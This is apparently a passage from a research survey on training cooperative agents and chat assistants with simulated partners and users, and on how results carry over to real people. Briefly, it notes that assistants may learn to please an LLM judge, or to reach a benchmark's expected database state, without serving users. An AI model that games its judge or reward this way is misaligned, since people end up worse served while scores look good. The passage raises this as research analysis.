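Every partner in such a pool is trying, well or badly, to maximize the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) shows how this can fail in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Customers order either onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so making only onion soup earns the most. All the agents in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent had never worked with a partner who used tomatoes. When its partner put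 tomatoes in a pot, it added onions, producing a mixed soup that no customer had ordered.

Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives simulated partners their own rewards. Two agents train together. One maximizes the task reward $R_t$, which comes from the game. The other maximizes a hidden reward $R_w$ that its companion can't see:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \cdots + w_m\phi_m.$$

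Each $\phi_i$ records whether a particular event happened at that step, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The weights $w_i$ are drawn at random. A partner with a positive weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions will fetch tomatoes even though this lowers the team's score.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This offers limited reassurance, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem for every way of playing. A partner with that reward can't gain by changing strategy. What the final agent learns depends on which rewards the designers sample, which depends on their list of events. To represent someone who dislikes being crowded, for example, the list would need an event for crowding.

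Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners with random weights and kept the 18 whose games differed most in how often each event happened. They added 18 partners that played only for the score, trained with MEP, a method that rewards a pool of partners for acting in varied ways. Keeping all the near-duplicates made the final agent worse in two of the three kitchens they checked, and leaving out the MEP partners made it worse in the most complicated one.

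They then tested the agent with scripted partners that were not in the pool. The table compares its average score with the best score that any of three rival methods achieved:

| Kitchen and scripted partner | Best rival | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: only puts tomatoes in pots | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato: adds tomatoes and delivers soup | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Counter Circuit: leaves onions on counters | 88.9 | 107.5 |
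| Counter Circuit: leaves dishes on counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Many Orders: adds tomatoes and delivers soup | 329.1 | 324.5 |

HSP had almost no advantage when paired with imitators of real players. In Counter Circuit, it scored about 107 and MEP scored about 110. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the imitators, which reproduced only a narrow range of how people played. A developer who had tested only with these imitators would have concluded that hidden preferences hardly matter.

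Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers for the human study and divided them into five groups, one for each kitchen. In the first stage, participants could do whatever they liked, and then ranked the agents by helpfulness. They preferred HSP by a clear margin. In the second stage, the researchers asked them to score as many points as possible.

Even then, some participants in Distant Tomato favoured tomatoes. The rival agents put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled pot about 0.4 times per game, compared with 0.21 for HSP. HSP was also the only agent that added tomatoes to a pot of tomatoes, which it did 1.41 times per game. Helping tomato cooks barely lowered its score with participants who preferred onions, which was 340, compared with 344 for the best rival. In the two simplest kitchens, all the methods did about equally well.

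This is the closest that research on Overcooked has come to a preference shift, but the final agent never learns to serve the hidden preference itself. It trains to maximize the task score with each biased partner:

$$\pi_A = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[J(\pi, \pi_w \mid R_t)\right].$$

In an assistance game, the last term would be $R_w$, the partner's own reward. HSP's agent is rewarded for the game's score instead, so it helps a partner who loves tomatoes because adding a third tomato to a pot with two is the quickest way to get points from that pot. If a partner likes to leave dishes on the counters, the agent learns to make soup despite the dishes, but it has no reason to leave more of them there.

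### New ways to make partners

A pool of 36 partners is still small. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) presents GAMMA, which turns such a pool into a continuous range of partners. A generative network learns from recorded games to summarize a player's style in a short vector and to produce the actions of a player with that style. The designers sample new vectors to create partners that were not in the original pool, and the agent trains with them. In tests with a human proxy, this improved the results of three earlier methods, especially in the two kitchens with the most ways to cooperate.

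GAMMA can also make better use of human data than a single imitator can. Its generative network can learn from recordings of people or from a mixture of human and simulated games, which adds human styles to the range of partners it can generate. Designers can then sample some parts of that range more often than others. But the network learns to fill the space between recorded styles, so it may not cover styles far from all of them.

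Another approach is to describe the partners in words. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for distinct ways to play, such as specializing in putting onions in the pot. The model then wrote each one as a short program. A second model checked whether the program's play matched the description, and a third suggested corrections. The reason for using descriptions is that two cooks can take different paths through the kitchen and still have the same strategy, so measuring differences in movement can overstate how varied a pool of partners is.

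In an experiment comparing PopGen with Fictitious Co-Play, most partners in the Fictitious Co-Play pool fetched onions, so the agent trained with them never loaded an onion into a pot, even when a new partner left that job to it. PopGen's agent divided its work about equally between loading onions, starting the pot, dishing up soup and serving it. When each agent was paired with the unfamiliar partner it did worst with, PopGen's agent averaged 31 points, compared with 11 for the best rival and 0 for Fictitious Co-Play. PopGen's result varied widely between training runs, and all the test partners were programs.

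### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues had considered whether the imitator helped because it exposed the agent to a wider variety of situations, rather than because it resembled a person. An imitator of people plays erratically, so an agent that trains with it encounters more varied situations. They thought this explanation unlikely because some of their other agents could also handle a variety of situations and still did badly, but they suggested testing it by training one agent in many different kitchens.

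*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that an agent trained only with copies of itself, but in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens, learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people, and in kitchens that were not part of its training. A convention such as "always use the top pot" was of little use during training because the pots' locations changed from kitchen to kitchen.

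Kang and colleagues get some of the same variety without building new kitchens. In their method, State-Blocked Coordination, simulated partners lose points for coming near a randomly chosen situation, such as standing in a particular spot, so they have to find another way to make soup. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself, and it isn't told what its partner is avoiding. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a dish, would produce useless partners, so the method gradually blocks such situations less often.

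The first number in each cell below is the average score with a copy of the same agent. The second is the score with an agent that the same method trained separately, which researchers call cross-play:

| | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 128 / 140 |
| GAMMA | 66 / 74 | 143 / 142 | 108 / 129 |
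| Many kitchens | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 112 / 81 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 193 / 160 |

Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment and ran the others as published, which may account for part of the difference. But the agent trained in many kitchens had 100 times as much training as theirs. In a study with 40 people, State-Blocked Coordination scored highest in all five kitchens and caused the fewest collisions per delivery. Participants also rated it the smoothest to work with.

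Training in many kitchens doesn't remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simpler game in which two players earn points only by going to the same one of two goals. An agent trained with copies of itself on many arrangements of the goals coped well when the goals moved, but did worse with a new partner. When both the arrangement and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. This method trains each partner in a pool on many kitchens, then trains the final agent with that pool, also on many kitchens. The final agent also has to predict the next moment of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's next action.

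Zhang and colleagues tested six methods with 73 people in two kitchens. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in them. Participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues could predict from the agent's internal state whether a simulated partner was a beginner, intermediate or expert. When they applied the same test to human partners, the people classified as experts reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. But the state didn't reveal much about what a particular partner intended to do. Recognizing skill helps the agent work with anyone who wants to make soup, but is little help in working out what else a partner might want.

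### Partners who change strategy midway

A best response to a pool of partners is supposed to adapt to each one, but it may just learn one compromise that works tolerably with all of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters to Bob, who has to guess the number. Each Alice has her own code. Bob learns the true number after every round, so he could work out the code within a few rounds. The more Alices a single Bob trains with, the worse he gets at this. Ni and colleagues get better results with several specialists and a separate network that chooses between them, in this game and in most of the Overcooked kitchens they tried.

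*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a similar division for partners who change their minds. Its method, TALENTS, learns a map of playing styles from recorded games, much as GAMMA does, and then sorts the styles into $K$ groups. The agent learns a suitable response to each group. With a new partner, it keeps a weight $w_c$ for each group $c$. After each of the partner's actions $a$, it first computes

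$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c\, p(a \mid c)^{\eta},$$

where $p(a \mid c)$ is the probability that a partner in group $c$ would act that way, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move. With $\eta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. The agent then mixes in a small equal share for every group:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The second step matters when a partner switches groups. Suppose there are two groups, and each action is twice as likely under the partner's current group as under the other. After 100 actions, Bayes' rule alone gives odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 for the current group. If the partner then switches, the odds take another 100 actions to return to even. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight of the other group never falls below 5%, and in this example it settles at about 9.5%. After a switch, that group becomes the more likely one within three actions.

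In the experiment on switching, the researchers replaced the partner with a different program halfway through the game. TALENTS adapted, while a version without the second step kept responding to the first partner's style and scored lower in the second half. That test used only programs, but people played with TALENTS in a separate study with 119 participants, where it scored significantly higher than GAMMA and an ordinary best response. The researchers didn't ask participants to switch strategies, so the study doesn't show how TALENTS handles a person who does.

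For a truly new style, the paper offers a guarantee that the agent does no worse than its response to the closest style it knows. But the underlying theorem only limits errors in predicting the partner's actions. A known style can predict most of someone's actions and still call for the wrong response, as happens in Albrecht and colleagues' examples of agents that reason from a list of wrong types. The researchers acknowledge that TALENTS can generalize only to people who behave much like the partners in its training data. TALENTS also did worse than the ordinary best response when paired with unfamiliar programs in Forced Coordination, where the cooks' roles are fixed.

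### How closely simulated partners resemble people

All these methods create variety artificially, so it may not match the variety found among people. Some evidence suggests that the two overlap. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to work badly with one another, so that each develops a different convention. In a test in Coordination Ring, 25 people followed a variety of conventions, several of which the method had discovered.

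*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) builds human limitations into its simulated partners instead. In the game, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners see the game with a short delay, need time to press a key, pause before the next press and overlook small changes in speed or angle. The researchers took these limits from laboratory studies of people and varied them slightly between partners.

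They compared these partners with 20 people who played the game alone. The simulated partners with human limits played more like people than ordinary trained agents did, but they were too similar to one another. People held down the main engine for 562 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 171 between players, while the simulated partners averaged 353, with a standard deviation of 49. A designer could match the average person fairly well and still leave out many real players.

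Simmons and colleagues also found that agents trained by two standard methods scored lower when their test partners were made differently from their training partners. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged 280 points with new partners made the same way as its training partners, and 233 with partners made in three other ways. For population-based training, in which a group of agents trains with one another, the score fell from 278 to 243. Testing an agent only with partners made the same way as its training partners therefore overestimates how well it plays with other kinds of partners, even if none of the test partners took part in its training.

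The agent trained with limited partners improved from 203 to 267 in the same comparison, mainly because limited partners were the hardest to work with. When Simmons and colleagues compared methods on the same unfamiliar partners, this agent did about as well as agents trained with the two standard methods. They plan to test all these agents with 100 people, which would also show whether rankings from simulated partners hold with people.

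### Do the agents know more partners, or just cook better?

An agent may do better with people because its training covered partners like them, or because it became better at the cooking task in general and can recover from an awkward situation whoever caused it. The difference matters for people unlike its training partners, because better coverage wouldn't help them, but general skill could if they have the same goal.

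The clearest evidence for coverage comes from experiments that change the partners and little else. Teiletche and colleagues gave each PopGen agent eight training partners and the same amount of training, but varied how many of the eight were distinct. With one or two distinct partners, every agent scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the hardest partner rose to as much as 39. HSP's result with tomatoes is similar, because the agents it was compared with had trained in the same kitchen for just as long, with pools of the same size. Those agents could cook well but had never learned to finish a tomato soup.

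General skill has evidence in its favour too. The agent that trained in many kitchens had no partner except copies of itself, yet in Coordination Ring it scored 175 with separately trained agents, compared with 41 for ordinary self-play. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the members of each partner pool disagree about what to do in the same situation:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \bar{\pi}) + \cdots + D(\pi_N \,\|\, \bar{\pi})}{N}\right],$$

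where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the $N$ partners' policies and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two policies' action probabilities in situation $s$. The result is zero if they all act alike. Their own pool scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31, and the pool from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* scored 0.43. So the method that did best with people had one of the least varied pools, and variety among its partners can't be the whole explanation.

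The scores with copies don't settle the question either. In Counter Circuit, Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with separately trained agents from 32 to 107 while the score with a copy fell from 158 to 103, which doesn't look like a general gain in skill. But copies benefit from their private conventions, so a more skilled agent without them could still score lower with a copy. State-Blocked Coordination improved both scores. Without the partners that avoid blocked situations, its score with separately trained agents in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38, though those partners may have taught it both to work with different people and to get out of difficult situations.

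Both explanations are probably right, but for different failures. If a partner does something, such as making tomato soup, that calls for a response the agent has never learned, the training pool has to include a partner who does it. If the problem is a blocked path or a dish in the wrong place, practice in varied situations may be enough. In the Many Orders kitchen, training with partners who had odd preferences also seems to have made the agent better at working with people who had ordinary ones. Participants trying to maximize the score earned 383 points with HSP and at most 324 with the other agents, mostly because those agents neglected the middle pot.

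### What the score leaves out

People played with the agents from Carroll et al., Strouse et al., Yu et al., Kang et al. and Zhang et al., with TALENTS, and with the agents trained for diverse conventions or in many kitchens. Teiletche et al. and Ni et al. tested their agents only with held-out programs. Simmons et al. have also done only this so far, because the 20 people in their study played alone.

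Even the studies with people mostly measure the team's score in the shared task and ask participants what the partner was like to work with. Participants in the TALENTS study could earn a bonus of up to $3 for good performance. Such a bonus gives a participant who would rather make tomato soup a reason to give up the idea, and if they do, the agent is not penalized for ignoring their preference.

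The free stage in the study by Yu and colleagues is the main exception. They treat people's judgement of the agents as more important than the score, because a person with unusual preferences may play in a way that earns less. But they asked participants which agent helped most without establishing what each participant had been trying to do, so participants may have preferred HSP mainly because it got in their way less. To find out whether it served their wishes, the researchers would have had to ask each participant for a goal and judge the game by that. A game can go well by that measure and still score low. In Distant Tomato, an agent that helps someone make tomato soup all game will usually score lower than one whose partner gives up and makes onion soup.

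## How do language-model assistants trained on simulated users fare with real ones?

Users of a chat assistant can say what they want, whereas a player in Overcooked who prefers to make tomato soup can only show it by fetching tomatoes. The language model behind the assistant has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing before training with simulated users. Both differences should make unusual people easier to serve. But conversation also gives people many more ways to behave unlike a simulated user, such as by leaving out half of what the assistant needs to know.

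### One assistant, different simulated users

Suh and colleagues measured how much the choice of simulated user matters by varying only the user simulator. All their assistants started from the same small chat model and learned with the same algorithm and judges.

A training run used roughly 100,000 conversations of up to five exchanges. The simulator received a hidden intent that the researchers had extracted from a real conversation in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models. Two other language models, which could see the intent, scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to earn higher scores.

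The usual simulator is a chat model instructed to role-play a human user. Suh and colleagues told theirs to put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. They compared it with a second simulator, the same chat model fine-tuned on the human side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations to predict what the person would write next and when they would stop.

Next, 283 people judged the assistants. Each participant picked a topic from a list and worked on a piece of writing about it, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Two assistants answered side by side for at least five turns. Each time, the participant chose the better answer, and the conversation continued from that answer.

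| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's average score in conversations with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked its answers no better than the original assistant's.

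Every simulator used the same set of intents, so the simulators differed mainly in how they expressed and pursued those intents. The result is therefore about behaviour shift. It is little guide to how either assistant would serve someone with an unusual aim, because the participants chose from a list of ordinary writing tasks.

### Personas, size and real messages

Suh and colleagues tried more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from other WildChat conversations. The assistant writes one reply, and language models not used in the training check it against about 11 requirements.

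| Simulated user in training | Win rate against original assistant | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player, real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player, real opening message and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Starting each conversation with a message written by a real person helped. Adding personas as well made no significant difference. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of its comparisons with the one trained without them. There were only a few personas, including an impatient user and a careless typist, so a richer set might have made a difference.

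Larger role-players didn't help much either. When the researchers gave the persona version a newer model, the share of satisfied requirements went from 57.7% to 57.5% with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 59.2% with 32 billion, and neither change was significant. With fine-tuned simulators, the share rose with size, from 60.7% with 7 billion parameters to 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. This is probably because a more capable chat model writes more fluently but not more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately.

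Much of the gain may come from the real messages rather than the simulation. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies within recorded conversations. It satisfied 61.0% of the requirements, matching the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In full conversations with simulators, this assistant did slightly worse.

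The assistants trained with the role-player and with the fine-tuned simulator did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. The largest gap was in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. These results come from WildBench, where language models judged the responses, because the 283 participants did only writing tasks. Suh and colleagues suggest that a problem with one correct answer tests the assistant's ability to solve it more than its ability to work with a user. If so, the quality of the simulator matters least on tasks where all users want the same answer.

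### Tests with an unfamiliar simulator

User studies are expensive, so Suh and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the kind of cross-testing that Laidlaw and colleagues used in Minecraft. For this they fine-tuned a second simulator on later WildChat conversations, in which people talked to newer models. The table shows average scores out of 100:

| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with role-player, real opening and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
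|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The test reveals a weakness that didn't show up with the role-player, and it ranks the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator first, as people did. But the assistant trained with the role-player also scored 12 points higher than the original with both fine-tuned simulators, and people noticed no improvement. One possible explanation is that the assistant learned to write responses that score well with this kind of judge, which was also used in training. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but a higher score doesn't mean that people will be better off.

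Short tests can also understate the problem. With the fine-tuned simulator, scores fell as conversations got longer, and fell more steeply for an assistant trained with a role-player. Each unfamiliar message takes the conversation a little further from anything in training, and the assistant's next reply has to continue from that point.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured what language models get wrong when they play users. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop while a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer across the same 165 tasks, and compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

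Simulated customers were too polite, too much alike and too ready with information. A real customer might open by asking for help with a return and give only a first name. A simulated one tends to supply a full name, an email address, an order number and the date of the order. Here is how often some kinds of message occurred:

| | Real people | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
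| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When something went wrong, simulated customers tended to politely try another approach, while people were more likely to complain. This made the simulated customers easier for the agent, which completed up to 77.8% of the tasks with them and 63.6% with people.

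Zhou and colleagues combine such differences in a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100. For each feature of behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, let $M$ be the simulator's value and $H$ the value for people. The similarity is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o's politeness scores $2 \times 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) \times 100 \approx 48$. The index averages six scores. Four cover behaviour (style, information sharing, requests for clarification and reactions to errors). The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, and the sixth compares the ratings both groups give it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

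A simulator could still score high without reproducing the variety among real customers. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of messages, the simulator would get a perfect score for politeness, even though some real customers are polite throughout and others never are.

The participants played assigned customers, so the study, like the Minecraft one, covers differences in behaviour but not unusual wishes. They didn't have to take the flights they booked, and people with their own money or holiday at stake might be even less patient.

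The participants' ratings also often disagreed with τ-bench's reward, which counts a task as a success if the agent leaves the company's database in the expected state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. Later audits found errors in some of the benchmark's tasks and rewards, which may account for part of the disagreement. But training on this reward could still teach an agent to produce the expected database state without satisfying the customer, even if the simulated customers were perfectly realistic.

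### Attempts at more realistic users

Zhou and colleagues tried to improve a simulator by giving GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on the differences they had found between simulated and real customers, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of its behaviour moved closer to people's. But its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates with it matched the human ones less well, apparently because correcting one habit by instruction disturbs others.

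Fine-tuning worked well for Suh and colleagues but did badly here. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best role-players. One of them, UserLM-8B, was also trained on WildChat conversations, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the customer. A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions, while WildChat users mostly wrote whatever they liked. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on such chats may not suit customer service.

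*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for personas. A language model repeatedly rewrites a short program that generates personas, starting from four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. Each version is scored on how human its simulated users seem and how well they cover the variety among real users.

To measure coverage, the researchers describe each conversation by 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. If $F$ is the set of these descriptions for simulated users and $H$ the set for real ones, the error is

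$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\min_{f \in F}\|h - f\| \;+\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\min_{h \in H}\|f - h\|.$$

The first term is large if some real users have no simulated user near them, and the second is large if some simulated users don't resemble any real user. For customer service, $H$ came from the conversations that Zhou and colleagues recorded.

Human judges mistook the resulting simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for ordinary simulators. In a study with live users, agents trained with these personas increased task success by 23% over the default. So better coverage of behaviour can help real people as well as raise a score. But the second term of the error pulls the personas towards the people in the recordings, so anyone unlike them has no simulated counterpart.

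In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) start from human conversations, as Suh and colleagues did, but also use people's own reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They then train their simulator to show 13 kinds of behaviour that make users hard to serve, such as withholding some of their criteria, raising their demands as the conversation goes on or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

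The researchers trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both with nine simulators that neither had trained with. Over eight kinds of task, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54 on average and the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.10. The MIMESIS agent scored higher with all nine simulators. A further method, in which a model turns the simulated user's private thoughts into notes for the agent during training, raised the average to 31.09.

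These tests involved no people, so we don't yet know whether people would notice the gain from MIMESIS. They might not, because the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with their role-player scored better with unfamiliar simulators but no better with people. The gain from MIMESIS was at least measured against another trained agent, and it holds for simulators from several developers.

Phan and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 completes 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when leading chat models play the customer, compared with 63.6% with real people. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with real people when GPT-5.2 was the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, part of the difference comes from the change of agent rather than from unrealistic customers.

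### Learning one person's taste from a few choices

The simulated users discussed so far differed mostly in how they behaved. Other studies give them different tastes and train the assistant to work out a new user's tastes from a few examples.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, treat each simulated user as one task in meta-learning. The model receives a few of the user's past choices between two answers, and has to predict which of two new answers this user would prefer. Over many users $i$, training adjusts the network's weights $\phi$ to minimize

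$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[L_\phi(x, y_1, y_2, c \mid D_i)\right],$$

where $D_i$ holds the user's past choices, $x$ is a new question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two possible answers, $c$ says which of them the user prefers, and $L_\phi$ is larger the worse the model predicts $c$. Since training over sampled principals pushes a learner towards Bayesian inference, the simulated users in effect supply the prior.

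The researchers created 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age group, region and gender. They borrowed the idea of wide variety from domain randomization, but they also wanted each persona to be consistent. If a description left a choice open, a language model picked an answer at random and added a line to the description so that later choices would agree with it. This stopped a persona from preferring vegan cakes in one question and steakhouses in the next.

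They also checked how much the users disagreed with one another and regenerated the data if they disagreed too much. Some agreement between users helps the model apply what it learned from one user to the next. But regenerating the data also removes some of the variety that would matter for an unusual person, because it makes users who disagree with almost everybody less likely.

With personas and questions not used in training, the model's answers beat the original chat model's 82.6% of the time. The researchers then recruited 50 people, evenly split by gender and continent to match the traits behind the personas. The participants first made some choices for the model to learn from, then compared answers to 11 new questions without knowing which were personalized. They preferred the personalized answer 68.2% of the time.

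The two rates differ by about 14 points, but this gap doesn't isolate how much performance drops when moving from simulated to real people. A language model judged the answers on behalf of the personas. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and dropped the cases in which its choice changed, which removes many close calls. They didn't filter the real people's choices this way. Real people are also less consistent than the personas, which a model had edited for consistency.

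Inconsistency alone could explain the gap. Suppose that the personalized answer really suits people 82.6% of the time, but that they pick at random in a share $s$ of comparisons. Their measured rate would be

$$0.826(1 - s) + 0.5s,$$

which equals 0.682 if $s$ is about 0.44. That is a lot of random choices, though not absurd if many pairs of answers are about equally good. Equally, people could have been perfectly consistent and the model could have misjudged their tastes more often. The two win rates can't tell these apart.

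Participants who share the personas' demographic traits may still fall outside the training distribution. A 70-year-old woman in South America may share her age, region and gender with 30 personas but her tastes with none. The study shows that training on simulated tastes helps real people on average, but it does not identify which participants had tastes missing from the personas.

### When a person's taste is a weighted sum

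Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, make the assumption about tastes explicit. They score an answer $y$ to a question $x$ for person $i$ as

$$r_i(x, y) = \lambda_{i,1} f_1(x, y) + \cdots + \lambda_{i,J} f_J(x, y).$$

The base functions $f_1, \ldots, f_J$ measure qualities such as formality or length and are the same for everyone, so only the weights $\lambda$ vary from person to person. The PReF method learns the base functions from many simulated users, then estimates a new person's weights from a few choices between pairs of answers. It selects the pairs that would most reduce its uncertainty, and 15 questions selected this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random.

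For their human study, the researchers learned the base functions from 84 simulated users. They defined seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as preferring long or short answers. Each user had two traits, and the 84 users covered every possible pair except the seven that combined opposites.

Twenty-eight volunteers then made 30 choices each. The first 15 were used to estimate each volunteer's weights, and the other 15 to test the result. The volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). So what the model learned from even such crude simulated users applied at least partly to real people.

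This formula works well for some off-support people. Someone who cares about short answers more than any simulated user did gets a larger weight, and someone with an unfamiliar mix of tastes gets an unfamiliar mix of weights. But no weights are correct for a person who cares about a quality that no base function measures. PReF will still find the weights that best fit her 15 choices, much as the heating assistant settled on 17 degrees for the woman who liked 14.

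### A thousand personas and an assistant that speaks first

Some assistants offer help unprompted, and people differ in when they want it. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to offer such help, using 1,000 simulated people. Each persona had a week of activities and a demographic profile based on US census statistics. The assistant made proposals at various points in the week, and the persona explained whether each one was welcome and how it should have been done.

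The researchers sorted these reactions into five categories: timing, priorities, how much the assistant may do on its own, tone, and adaptation to the situation. The model learned both to recognize which categories mattered at a given moment and to respond. In tests with simulated people, it correctly decided whether to interrupt in 81.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model. It did as well or slightly better on kinds of activity that the researchers had held out of training.

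The assistant adapts to each person by adjusting its internal activity, without changing its weights. For each of the five categories, it averages this activity over the responses the person rejected and, separately, over the person's descriptions of what they wanted instead. It then adds the difference between the two averages to its internal activity from then on, more strongly if the complaints continue. Thirty-four people tried the assistant in illustrated everyday scenes. They preferred the personalized responses more often, and reported more trust, comfort and satisfaction as the assistant adapted.

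The participants reacted to pictured situations rather than to interruptions in their own lives. The simulated weeks also had more work and less travel than real ones. Work made up 24.0% of simulated activities, compared with 6.5% for a matched sample in a US time-use survey, and travel made up 8.0% compared with 17.4%. An assistant trained on these weeks has practised far more with people at work than with people travelling, although it has met both.

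### Who is missing from the simulated population

These win rates are all averages, so a new assistant can win more than half the time overall and still be worse for some people. For example, a 58.1% win rate could mean that nine in ten people prefer the new assistant 60% of the time, while the tenth prefers it only 41% of the time and would be better off with the old one.

There is little research yet on which groups lose out. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), cited by Zhou and colleagues, examines demographic disparities among simulated users in τ-bench's shop tasks and concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Zhou and colleagues caution that their own participants came from a single, mostly English-speaking US population, while real users differ in background, expertise and willingness to correct a system. The human score of 92.7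 therefore shows how closely people from that one population resemble one another.

How the simulators were built suggests which users are most at risk. After deleting duplicates from the WildChat data, Suh and colleagues kept only English conversations, which removed 43% of what remained. Their fine-tuned simulator therefore learned from English-speaking users of one free chatbot in 2023 and 2024. Xuan and colleagues used US profiles and left out everyone under 18. Either assistant may still serve teenagers or Hindi speakers well, but neither simulated population gives a reason to expect it.

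Prompted personas may fill these gaps less well than their number suggests, because a model can give similar answers under different personas. Singh and colleagues had a language model answer the same question ten times and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.94 at a setting that makes the model's wording more random. It fell only to 0.81 when the model took on a different persona for each answer. It reached 0.71 when the researchers first asked for different points of view on the question and then used several models to write the answers.

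Personas can also vary in unrealistic ways. Phan and colleagues cite evidence from another group that telling a model to act a certain way produces exaggerated behaviour, and that the result depends on the model. A developer who asks for an impatient user may get a caricature, and real impatient people might still find the assistant slow to get to the point.

### What pretraining might already cover

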